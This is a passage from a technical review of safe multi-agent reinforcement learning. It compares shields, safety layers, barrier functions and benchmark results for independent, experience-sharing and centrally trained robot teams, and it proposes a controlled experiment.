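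Each agent has to know which contract is in force and observe enough to work out its own permitted actions. The agents must therefore agree on each switch without communicating while they act. The paper proves that the team can still reach the best safe return if some contract in the collection permits the best safe policy, but it does not prove that training will find that policy.

Tests on six tasks used independent PPO and independent Q-learning, with three runs of a million steps each. On three of the tasks, including Pressure Plate, no ordinary separate shields can enforce the chosen specification. Where such shields exist, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using the ordinary shields, and came close to the results of a central shield with a central policy. Three runs are modest evidence. Finding contracts also takes some search. In a task with a line of cars, 22 of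 the 12,001 candidate contracts passed the check.

### Agents that see only part of the situation

The methods described so far require every agent to observe enough to follow the shield, which is a strong assumption for robots that see only a few cells around them. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) removes this requirement. Each local shield lists every situation consistent with what its agent has observed and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The designer must supply the possible starting states and a description of how actions change the state and what each agent then observes.

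With memory, shields can protect even blind agents. At the doorway, they could let Robot 1 go at the first step and Robot 2 at the second. Each robot only needs to count the steps, even though its observation never changes.

Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with a more permissive one on four-by-four grids with nine obstacles. The agents chose at random among their permitted actions. No shielded team collided, but the permissive shield sometimes could not find any action it could guarantee to be safe.

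| Agents and sight | No shield: collided / all reached targets | Cautious shield: all reached targets | Permissive shield: failed / all reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 cells | 72.7% / 27.3% | 5.1% | 0% / 92.9% |
| 2 agents, 1 cell | 72.7% / 27.3% | 5.5% | 0% / 90.6% |
| 2 agents, blind | 72.7% / 27.3% | 4.6% | 32.5% / 29.5% |
| 3 agents, 2 cells | 96.9% / 3.1% | 0.9% | 2.2% / 53.3% |
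| 3 agents, 1 cell | 96.9% / 3.1% | 0.6% | 41.4% / 25.6% |

The zero collision rate therefore needs careful interpretation. In 41.4% of runs with three agents that saw one cell, the permissive shield could not find a safe action, and a real robot would still have to act. The cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents where they were.

Yang and Yoshida also trained Q-learners on a smaller grid with two agents, where neither shield failed. The shielded learners had no collisions during training. The agents that reached their targets most often were those trained with the permissive shield and those trained without a shield but given the permissive one afterwards.

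### Shields that make unsafe actions less likely

A probabilistic logic shield does not forbid an action outright. It lowers the action's probability according to the risk. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to independent Q-learning and independent PPO, and also to versions that share critics or whole networks. If π is the agent's own policy, the shielded policy is

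π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s, a) is the estimated probability that action a is safe, and P(safe | s) is its average under π. A short logic program computes these probabilities from what the agent senses. During learning, an extra term in the objective penalises policies that the shield rates as unsafe.

Suppose both robots at the doorway go half the time, and each robot's shield uses the other robot's probability of going. Go is then safe with probability 0.5 and Wait with probability 1, so the robot's chosen action is safe with an average probability of 0.75. Each shield lowers its robot's probability of Go to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75, or one third, and the collision rate falls from 25% to 11%.

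If only Robot 1 has a shield, the collision rate is 17%, but the longer-term effect may be better. Robot 1 now goes a third of the time, so Robot 2 earns 6.7 on average from Go and 3.3 from Wait, and it learns to go more often. As it does, the shield further lowers Robot 1's probability of going. In the end Robot 2 always goes, Robot 1 always waits, and the team earns 10 without collisions. With a shield on both robots, nothing pushes them into different roles.

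Chatterji and Acar report that shielding only some agents can significantly improve safety, and that shielded agents influence unshielded ones. They tested this in small games where agents decide whether to cooperate, such as by hunting a stag together or contributing to a common fund. Safety in these games includes following a norm or staying close to a chosen equilibrium, so the results are only indirect evidence about collisions.

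The guarantee is also weaker than for the other shields. A shielded policy is at least as safe as the unshielded one in expectation, but individual steps can still be unsafe. The shield also has to update its risk estimate as the partner learns. If Robot 1's shield still uses an estimate of 0.1 for Robot 2's probability of going when the true value is 0.5, it lowers Robot 1's probability of going only from 0.5 to 0.47.

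### Safety layers for continuous actions

Robots that choose a speed or an acceleration have infinitely many possible actions, so a shield cannot list the safe ones. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues add a safety layer to MADDPG instead. For each constraint j, a neural network g learns how the agents' joint action a changes the cost in the next step:

next cost cⱼ(x′) ≈ cⱼ(x) + gⱼ(x) · a

The layer then finds the joint action that keeps every predicted cost within its limit and is closest to the one proposed. Suppose two robots 1.2 metres apart must stay at least 1 metre apart. They propose to move towards each other by 0.3 and 0.1 metres, which would leave them 0.8 metres apart. The smallest correction takes 0.1 metres off each move, so the first robot advances 0.2 metres and the second stays where it is. The calculation needs the state and proposed action of every agent, so the agents cannot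 act independently even though each policy uses only local information.

With several constraints, the hard version of the layer may have no solution. If the same robots start 0.5 metres apart and can each retreat at most 0.2 metres, they cannot get more than 0.9 metres apart. A robot between two others has a similar problem when moving away from one brings it too close to the other. The soft version lets each cost exceed its limit by ε, at a penalty of 1,000 per unit. In the first example, it would make both robots retreat as far as they can. If a safe correction exists and the penalty is large enough, the two versions give the same result.

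Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained three agents to reach their targets without colliding, using ten random seeds and 8,000 episodes per seed. Under normal conditions, agents using either version of the safety layer never collided during training or testing. In the harder tests, the agents started in unsafe positions or were pushed at random after each step. The soft version greatly reduced violations compared with no safety layer, though not always to zero. In the test with random pushes, the reward grew about as fast with either version as without a safety layer.

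Two steps of the method weaken the claim of safe training. The networks first learn from random actions, which can cause collisions before the safety layer exists. The published algorithm also adds exploration noise after the correction, so the agents' final action can differ from the corrected action.

### Barrier functions and conflicting constraints

A safety layer that looks one step ahead can approve a speed from which the robots can no longer stop. Filters based on control barrier functions reduce this risk by limiting how quickly a safety margin h may shrink:

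h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

With α = 0.25, a margin of 2 metres can fall no lower than 1.5 metres in the next step and 1.125 in the one after. The closer the robots get, the more slowly they must approach, so the margin never reaches zero. This works only if the robots can always brake hard enough to obey the rule, which the designer has to ensure by choosing a suitable h and α.

Xiao and colleagues compared such a filter, a barrier function added to MADDPG, with their dynamic shields. In a task where 12 agents spread out to reach targets, the barrier function had an average reward of −138 and the shields −129, both with no collisions. MADDPG with only a collision penalty scored −141 and had 38.2 collisions. With four agents, the barrier function did slightly better than the shields, at −75 against −77. The barrier function therefore seems to restrict agents more than necessary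 as the space gets crowded.

More recent methods try to make filters easier to run or obtain. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots, for instance, need their central filter only during training. Yang and Yoshida mention work from 2025 that trains shields for cases where no explicit model or specification is available. A learned shield can be wrong where it has little data, and it usually has the least data on dangerous situations.

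Barrier functions can conflict, just as the constraints in a safety layer can. If avoiding one neighbour requires a robot to move at least 0.2 metres to the right and avoiding another limits that move to 0.1 metres, no action satisfies both constraints. A shield computed over all future steps before training marks the states with such conflicts as losing and keeps the team out of them. A filter that checks only one step ahead detects the conflict only when the robots are already in such a state.

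### What a shield changes for each approach

A shield protects independent learners from the danger of both becoming less cautious at the same time. Without one, the doorway robots both raised their probability of going from 0.1 to 0.8 at once and collided in 64% of episodes. When Robot 1 has right of way, Robot 2 always waits, so Robot 1 can raise its probability of going quickly without risking a collision. The value of going also stays the same for Robot 1 during training, because nothing Robot 2 learns can make going unsafe. The robots still learn separately, but someone has to build their shields from a joint model before training.

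When agents share experience, a shield makes errors from the partner mismatch less harmful. Suppose Robot 1 goes half the time, Robot 2's shield makes it wait, and both learn with SEAC. The team earns nothing when Robot 1 waits and an average of 5 when Robot 2 waits, so Robot 1 estimates from the pooled data that Wait is worth 2.5 instead of 0. This error may slow Robot 1's learning, but it cannot cause a collision.

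Separate shields can also give different roles to two robots that share one network. Robot 1's experience raises the network's probability of Go, while Robot 2's shield keeps it waiting, and the team reaches a return of 10. Penalties for blocked actions are less suitable for sharing, because training the shared network on Robot 2's penalty for proposing Go also makes Robot 1, the only robot allowed to go, less likely to choose it, unless the network's input identifies the robot it is controlling.

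A shield changes what a centralised critic can learn. If a central shield blocks every Go-Go, the critic is trained only on rewards of 0 for Wait-Wait and 10 for each combination in which one robot goes. A critic that adds up the two robots' contributions would then value Go-Go at 20, and both policies would learn to propose it. For independent learners, Melcer and colleagues add an artificial training example with a penalty of 10 for each blocked action, which would work here too. A working shield also keeps the collision cost at zero, so a cost critic has no collisions to learn from and a Lagrange multiplier on collisions has nothing to respond to. The multiplier is more useful for costs that the shield does not cover, such as energy use.

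## What comparisons of the three approaches show

Researchers who propose a safe learning method usually choose the baselines they test it against. Ranking the three approaches would require training independent learners, agents that share experience and agents with centralised critics on the same tasks, under the same cost limit, and recording their costs throughout training. Large comparisons of returns exist, but a limited literature search found no study that gives all three approaches the same constraint mechanism and reports their costs during training.

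Recent benchmarks with safety costs each cover part of this comparison. *PowerZooJax* uses independent PPO for its multi-agent tasks. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for running power grids, uses QPLEX, MAPPO and a Lagrangian version of MAPPO as baselines, all of which train centrally. Patel and Truong compare five methods, all with centralised critics. The tasks are too different to combine these results into one ranking.

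### Returns on cooperative tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of returns. It compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five random seeds each. Three of the algorithms learn independently, four use a centralised critic, and two learn a central value function that splits into one part per agent. SEAC is not included. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and kept those settings for the environment's other tasks.

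In each of two pairs, the algorithms are almost identical apart from the critic. One pair uses PPO, and the other uses advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler method that uses each batch of data for only one update. The table gives the best return with a local critic, then with a centralised one.

| Task | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 / 8.4 | 20.2 / 21.2 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 / 32.5 | 31.8 / 49.4 |
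| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 6.5 / 10.3 | 19.8 / 27.0 |
| Food collection, 3 agents | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| StarCraft, *corridor* | 18.6 / 9.0 | 18.0 / 17.1 |
| StarCraft, *MMM2* | 10.7 / 10.4 | 11.4 / 17.8 |

The centralised critic helped most with four robots in a warehouse, where it raised PPO's return by 55% in one layout and 36% in the other. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots have to coordinate to avoid getting stuck in narrow passages, while two rarely get stuck. In the food task, the agents see the whole grid, so a centralised critic has no extra information. On the *corridor* map, the centralised critic halved A2C's return, but PPO did about equally well with either critic. In Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' comparison, however, independent PPO far outperformed MAPPO on that map. Tuning and implementation apparently can matter as much as the type of critic.

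All the returns in the table come from agents that shared their networks, including the "independent" ones, so the table compares two versions of experience sharing. The researchers also trained all nine algorithms with separate networks. On average across them, sharing networks raised returns in every environment except the simplest games, and the gain seemed largest where rewards were sparse. The researchers caution that these average differences do not look statistically significant.

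One of those simple games closely resembles the doorway. Two agents earn 10 if one picks the first action and the other picks the third. If both pick the first or both pick the third, they receive a penalty. If both pick the middle action, they safely earn 2. They play 25 times per episode, so the best possible return is 250. All nine algorithms reached 250 when the penalty was zero, but only about 50, the return for always picking the middle action, when it was 25 or more. A return of 250 was still possible, because agents that have learned to coordinate never receive the penalty. Centralised critics did not help the agents reach that return, and the results do not show how often the agents received the penalty while learning.

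More recent comparisons do not settle the question. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms on harder cooperative tasks, with five seeds and mostly default or previously recommended settings. All 11 use centralised training, so the benchmark has no independent learner. It includes CDS, which extends QPLEX by encouraging agents to behave differently while they share their most useful experience. With four robots in a tiny warehouse, CDS had a return of 27.4 and QPLEX 11.7. But on two food-collection tasks, CDS had a return of zero and QPLEX about 0.6. Papadopoulos and colleagues credit experience sharing for part of CDS's success, but they did not test it separately from the incentive to behave differently.

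*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test. Two predators hunted two prey on a small grid and a larger one, for 200,000 episodes each and with ten seeds per condition. Independent Q-learners each had their own table of action values, while central Q-learners shared one table of values for their team's joint actions. Central learning made both predators and prey perform worse on both grids, and central predators coordinated no more than independent ones. When the predators acted on the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey 42% sooner on the small grid, but only when the agents had unlimited stamina. This did not help in any condition on the larger grid, because the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. Central learning had little chance to help in this task, since a single predator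 could catch prey alone.

Atif and Atif found that the winner on the larger grid depended on how the program chose between actions with equal values, even though the agents had passed a test of whether they had learned anything. This tie-breaking rule can also affect safety. If two untrained robots at the doorway value Go and Wait equally and always pick the first action on the list, Go, both will go in the first episode.

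### Why returns do not rank violations

In the doorway game, two robots that each go with probability 0.2 get an average return of 3.2, as do two that each go with probability 0.8. The first pair collides in 4% of episodes and the second in 64%, but a benchmark that reports only returns would score the two pairs equally.

The method with the higher return can be less safe. In *PowerZooJax*, a single agent decides which of 54 generators to run. PPO without a constraint ran the grid for £1.58 million a day but overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations. A Lagrangian version reduced overloads to 6% but cost £3.50 million a day. When the researchers cut the lines' capacity to 85%, the overload rates rose to 49% for unconstrained PPO and 16% for the Lagrangian version.

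Return and safety do not always conflict. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024), a single-agent study, describes navigation tasks in which collisions hinder the agent, so more collisions mean lower returns. But it also notes that Lagrangian methods often violate their constraints during training, which lets agents explore more and learn better behaviour. A centralised critic could therefore raise returns either by preventing collisions or by letting the team take more risks.

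Some benchmarks subtract a penalty for collisions from the reward, but a team with a higher reward may still collide more often. In the Spread task that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, agents earn reward for covering landmarks and lose reward for hitting each other, so a team that covers the landmarks quickly can outscore a slower team that collides less.

### Measures of safety that can disagree

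Patel and Truong's feasible return counts only policies within the budget, and Zheng and colleagues' safe success counts only episodes that the team completes without a violation. Two other measures are useful for comparing safe learners. Cumulative training cost is the total cost across all training episodes, including costs caused by random exploration. Final cost is the finished policy's average cost in test episodes.

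Suppose two teams each train for 2,000 episodes with a cost budget of 10 per episode. Team A's cost falls steadily from 100 to 0 over the first 1,000 episodes and stays at 0. Team B's cost is 20 throughout.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training cost | about 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Total cost in excess of the budget | about 40,500 | 20,000 |
| Episodes over budget | about 900 | 2,000 |
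| Worst episode | 100 | 20 |
| Final cost | 0 | 20 |

Run A ends within the limit and run B does not, but run A has the higher cumulative cost. Run B also has no feasible return, because it never had a policy within the limit. If training continued, run B's cumulative cost would overtake run A's after 2,500 episodes. Cumulative cost matters most if each unit of cost is a damaged robot, while final cost matters more if training takes place in a simulator and only the finished policy runs on real robots.

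Patel and Truong's results show similar disagreements. The table gives their averages over the speed-limit tasks, where the budget was 25. Peak cost is the highest average cost in any round of test episodes during training.

| Method | Feasible return | Final cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 536 | 792 |
| MAPPO | 866 | 525 | 855 |
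| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |

HAPPO has no constraint and finished far over budget, but its feasible return is higher than MACPO's. This is probably because feasible return is the return of the best policy that complied at any point in training. A fast learner may comply early, before it learns that breaking the limit brings a higher return. Feasible return is a fair measure if the designer intends to deploy that early policy, but it does not describe how the team behaved during the rest of training.

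Peak cost does not measure training violations directly either, because Patel and Truong measured it in separate test episodes in which the policies did not randomise. If each robot at the doorway goes with probability 0.4, the two collide in 16% of training episodes but never in such a test, where both take their more likely action, Wait. *TraCeS* (2025), a single-agent study, avoids this problem by plotting costs in the training environment separately from test results.

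Safe success can rank methods differently from the other measures because it also depends on whether the team finishes the task. For example, a team that never moves has zero cost but no safe successes. In Zheng and colleagues' package task with one obstacle, unconstrained MAPPO violated the limit far more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian but had slightly more safe successes.

How researchers process the data can also hide accidents. OmniSafe, a software library for single-agent safe learning, reports the largest violation during training and how often the cost stayed within the limit. However, its published plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could include the worst accidents. Ending episodes early can also make an unsafe team look safer. In the grid benchmark of Marchesini and colleagues, an episode can last 28 simulated days but ends at once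 if the grid can no longer meet demand. A team that causes a blackout on the first day has little time to overload any lines, so its cost per episode may be lower than that of a team that keeps the grid running. Reporting cost per step and counting blackouts separately would show the difference.

### What confounds the existing results

Constrained methods are often compared only with unconstrained baselines, as in the early tests of MACPO, and beating those shows only that the constraint has some effect. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained to follow rules written in ordinary language committed significantly fewer violations than strong baselines, at similar task performance. This result is stronger evidence for the method if the baselines also had a cost signal.

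Many comparisons change the critic along with other parts of the algorithm. If Gu and colleagues' MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer violations than independent PPO with a multiplier, either its centralised critic or its sequential updates could be the reason. *Quantum Frog* compares independent Q-learning with individual rewards with MAPPO, which has a centralised critic and a team reward, so the algorithm, critic and reward all differ. Atif and Atif added independent learners that received the team's reward, so they could measure the reward's effect separately.

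Parameter sharing often varies too. In the benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, every algorithm except HAPPO shares policy networks across agents. With four robots in the small warehouse, HAPPO's return was 9.7 and MAPPO's was 4.1. HAPPO also updates its agents in sequence, so this result does not show whether separate networks helped. When a study reports only that it used IPPO or MAPPO, readers cannot tell how much experience the agents shared.

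Two methods with the same name can handle cost differently. Zheng and colleagues' version of MAPPO-Lagrangian resets its multipliers at the start of each agent's update, while Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL against versions whose multipliers hardly changed. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) argues that MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier using the average cost advantage, which can take many iterations to become accurate, and proposes a method that uses a separate cost estimator instead. A weak multiplier can make an approach look unsafe when the constraint mechanism is at fault.

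Differences in the amount of training matter more for safety than for returns. Papoudakis and colleagues gave algorithms that discard old data ten times as many steps as those that reuse it, which is reasonable for comparing returns in a simulator. But at equal collision rates per step, the algorithms that discard data would have ten times as many collisions. Settings tuned for the highest return may also produce many violations, and on real robots the tuning runs themselves would cause collisions.

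A few experiments address part of the question. Du and colleagues compared shared and separate policies under the same constrained update, and Melcer and colleagues compared different shields on independent learners. Neither study includes all three approaches.

### Designing the missing experiment

A direct test would combine the three training approaches with three ways of handling cost (none, a multiplier and a shield) and two levels of observation (full and partial), for 18 conditions. It could use a small warehouse with doorways that only one robot can pass through at a time and shelves that stick out into the aisles. Experimenters should count collisions with shelves separately from collisions between robots, because sharing experience should help robots avoid fixed hazards more than it helps them avoid each other.

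All three approaches should use the same PPO update, network size and batch size, and all agents should update at the same time and keep their own policies. The only differences should be that agents that share experience also train on their teammates' data, with SEAC's importance weights, and that centralised critics receive the global state.

A single network for the whole team would be a useful fourth approach to compare. It should not replace SEAC's form of sharing, because it would change both the roles the robots can take and the data they learn from.

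Experimenters can check the design of a comparison by letting every agent observe the full state. A local critic then receives the same state as a centralised one, so independent learners and agents with centralised critics should perform alike. If they do not, the experimenters have probably changed something besides the critic's information. Any further difference that appears under partial observation is more likely to come from that information.

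In the multiplier conditions, every agent would receive the team's cost and have a cost critic of the same type as its reward critic. The multipliers would start at the same value and use the same step size, so they would stay equal without a central machine. In the shield conditions, all three approaches should use the same separate shields, because a central shield would give independent learners information they are not supposed to have. With partial observation, the shields may use only what each agent has observed. The experimenters should record how often a shield changes an action or finds no safe action, and how often the robots collide after the shield is removed.

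Each condition should have the same number of training steps and tuning trials. The experimenters could choose the settings with the lowest training cost among those that reach a required return, and report the violations from tuning separately. They should report both the total cost and each team's cost before it first reaches the required return, since a team that learns slowly can appear cautious.

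The usual five seeds may be too few. Atif and Atif compared methods seed by seed with an exact Wilcoxon test, which tests whether one method wins more consistently than chance would explain. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even a method that wins on every seed cannot meet the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. The 18 conditions allow 18 comparisons between pairs of approaches, and correcting for that number lowers the strictest threshold to about 0.003. With twenty seeds, a method could lose on a few and still meet that threshold. The experimenters should also record their predictions in advance, as Atif and Atif did.

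Computing time should not be a serious obstacle. *PowerZooJax* trained 12 cooperating agents for 10 million steps in 79 seconds on one graphics card, versus about 17 hours when the simulation ran on ordinary processors. At that speed, 18 conditions with 20 seeds each would take about eight hours. Tuning and larger critics would add time, and someone would have to write an equally fast warehouse simulator and build the shields.

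### Which results would favour each approach

Conditions with a multiplier and partial observation are the most informative. The case for independent learners would be strongest if they reached the required return under these conditions with no more training cost than the other two approaches. This would suggest that the danger of several agents relaxing their caution at once is small in practice, or that small policy updates are enough to control it. A central machine would then be hard to justify on safety grounds.

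The case for sharing experience would be strongest if it greatly reduced collisions with shelves without adding collisions between robots. With four robots, perfect sharing could cut shelf collisions to about a quarter of what they would be without sharing. If collisions at the doorways rose, the partner mismatch would be the likely cause, and designers should share only data about fixed hazards.

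The case for centralised critics would be strongest if they reduced collisions between robots under partial observation but made no difference under full observation, since this would suggest that the critic's extra information caused the reduction. If they raised returns without improving safety, they would be useful only for improving performance.

A shield could make the choice of training approach less important. If the three approaches differed with a multiplier but had similar returns with a shield, a designer with a reliable safety model could choose the one that is easiest to run. If one approach had much higher returns with a shield, or collided much less after the shield was removed, the choice would matter even for teams that never collide during training.
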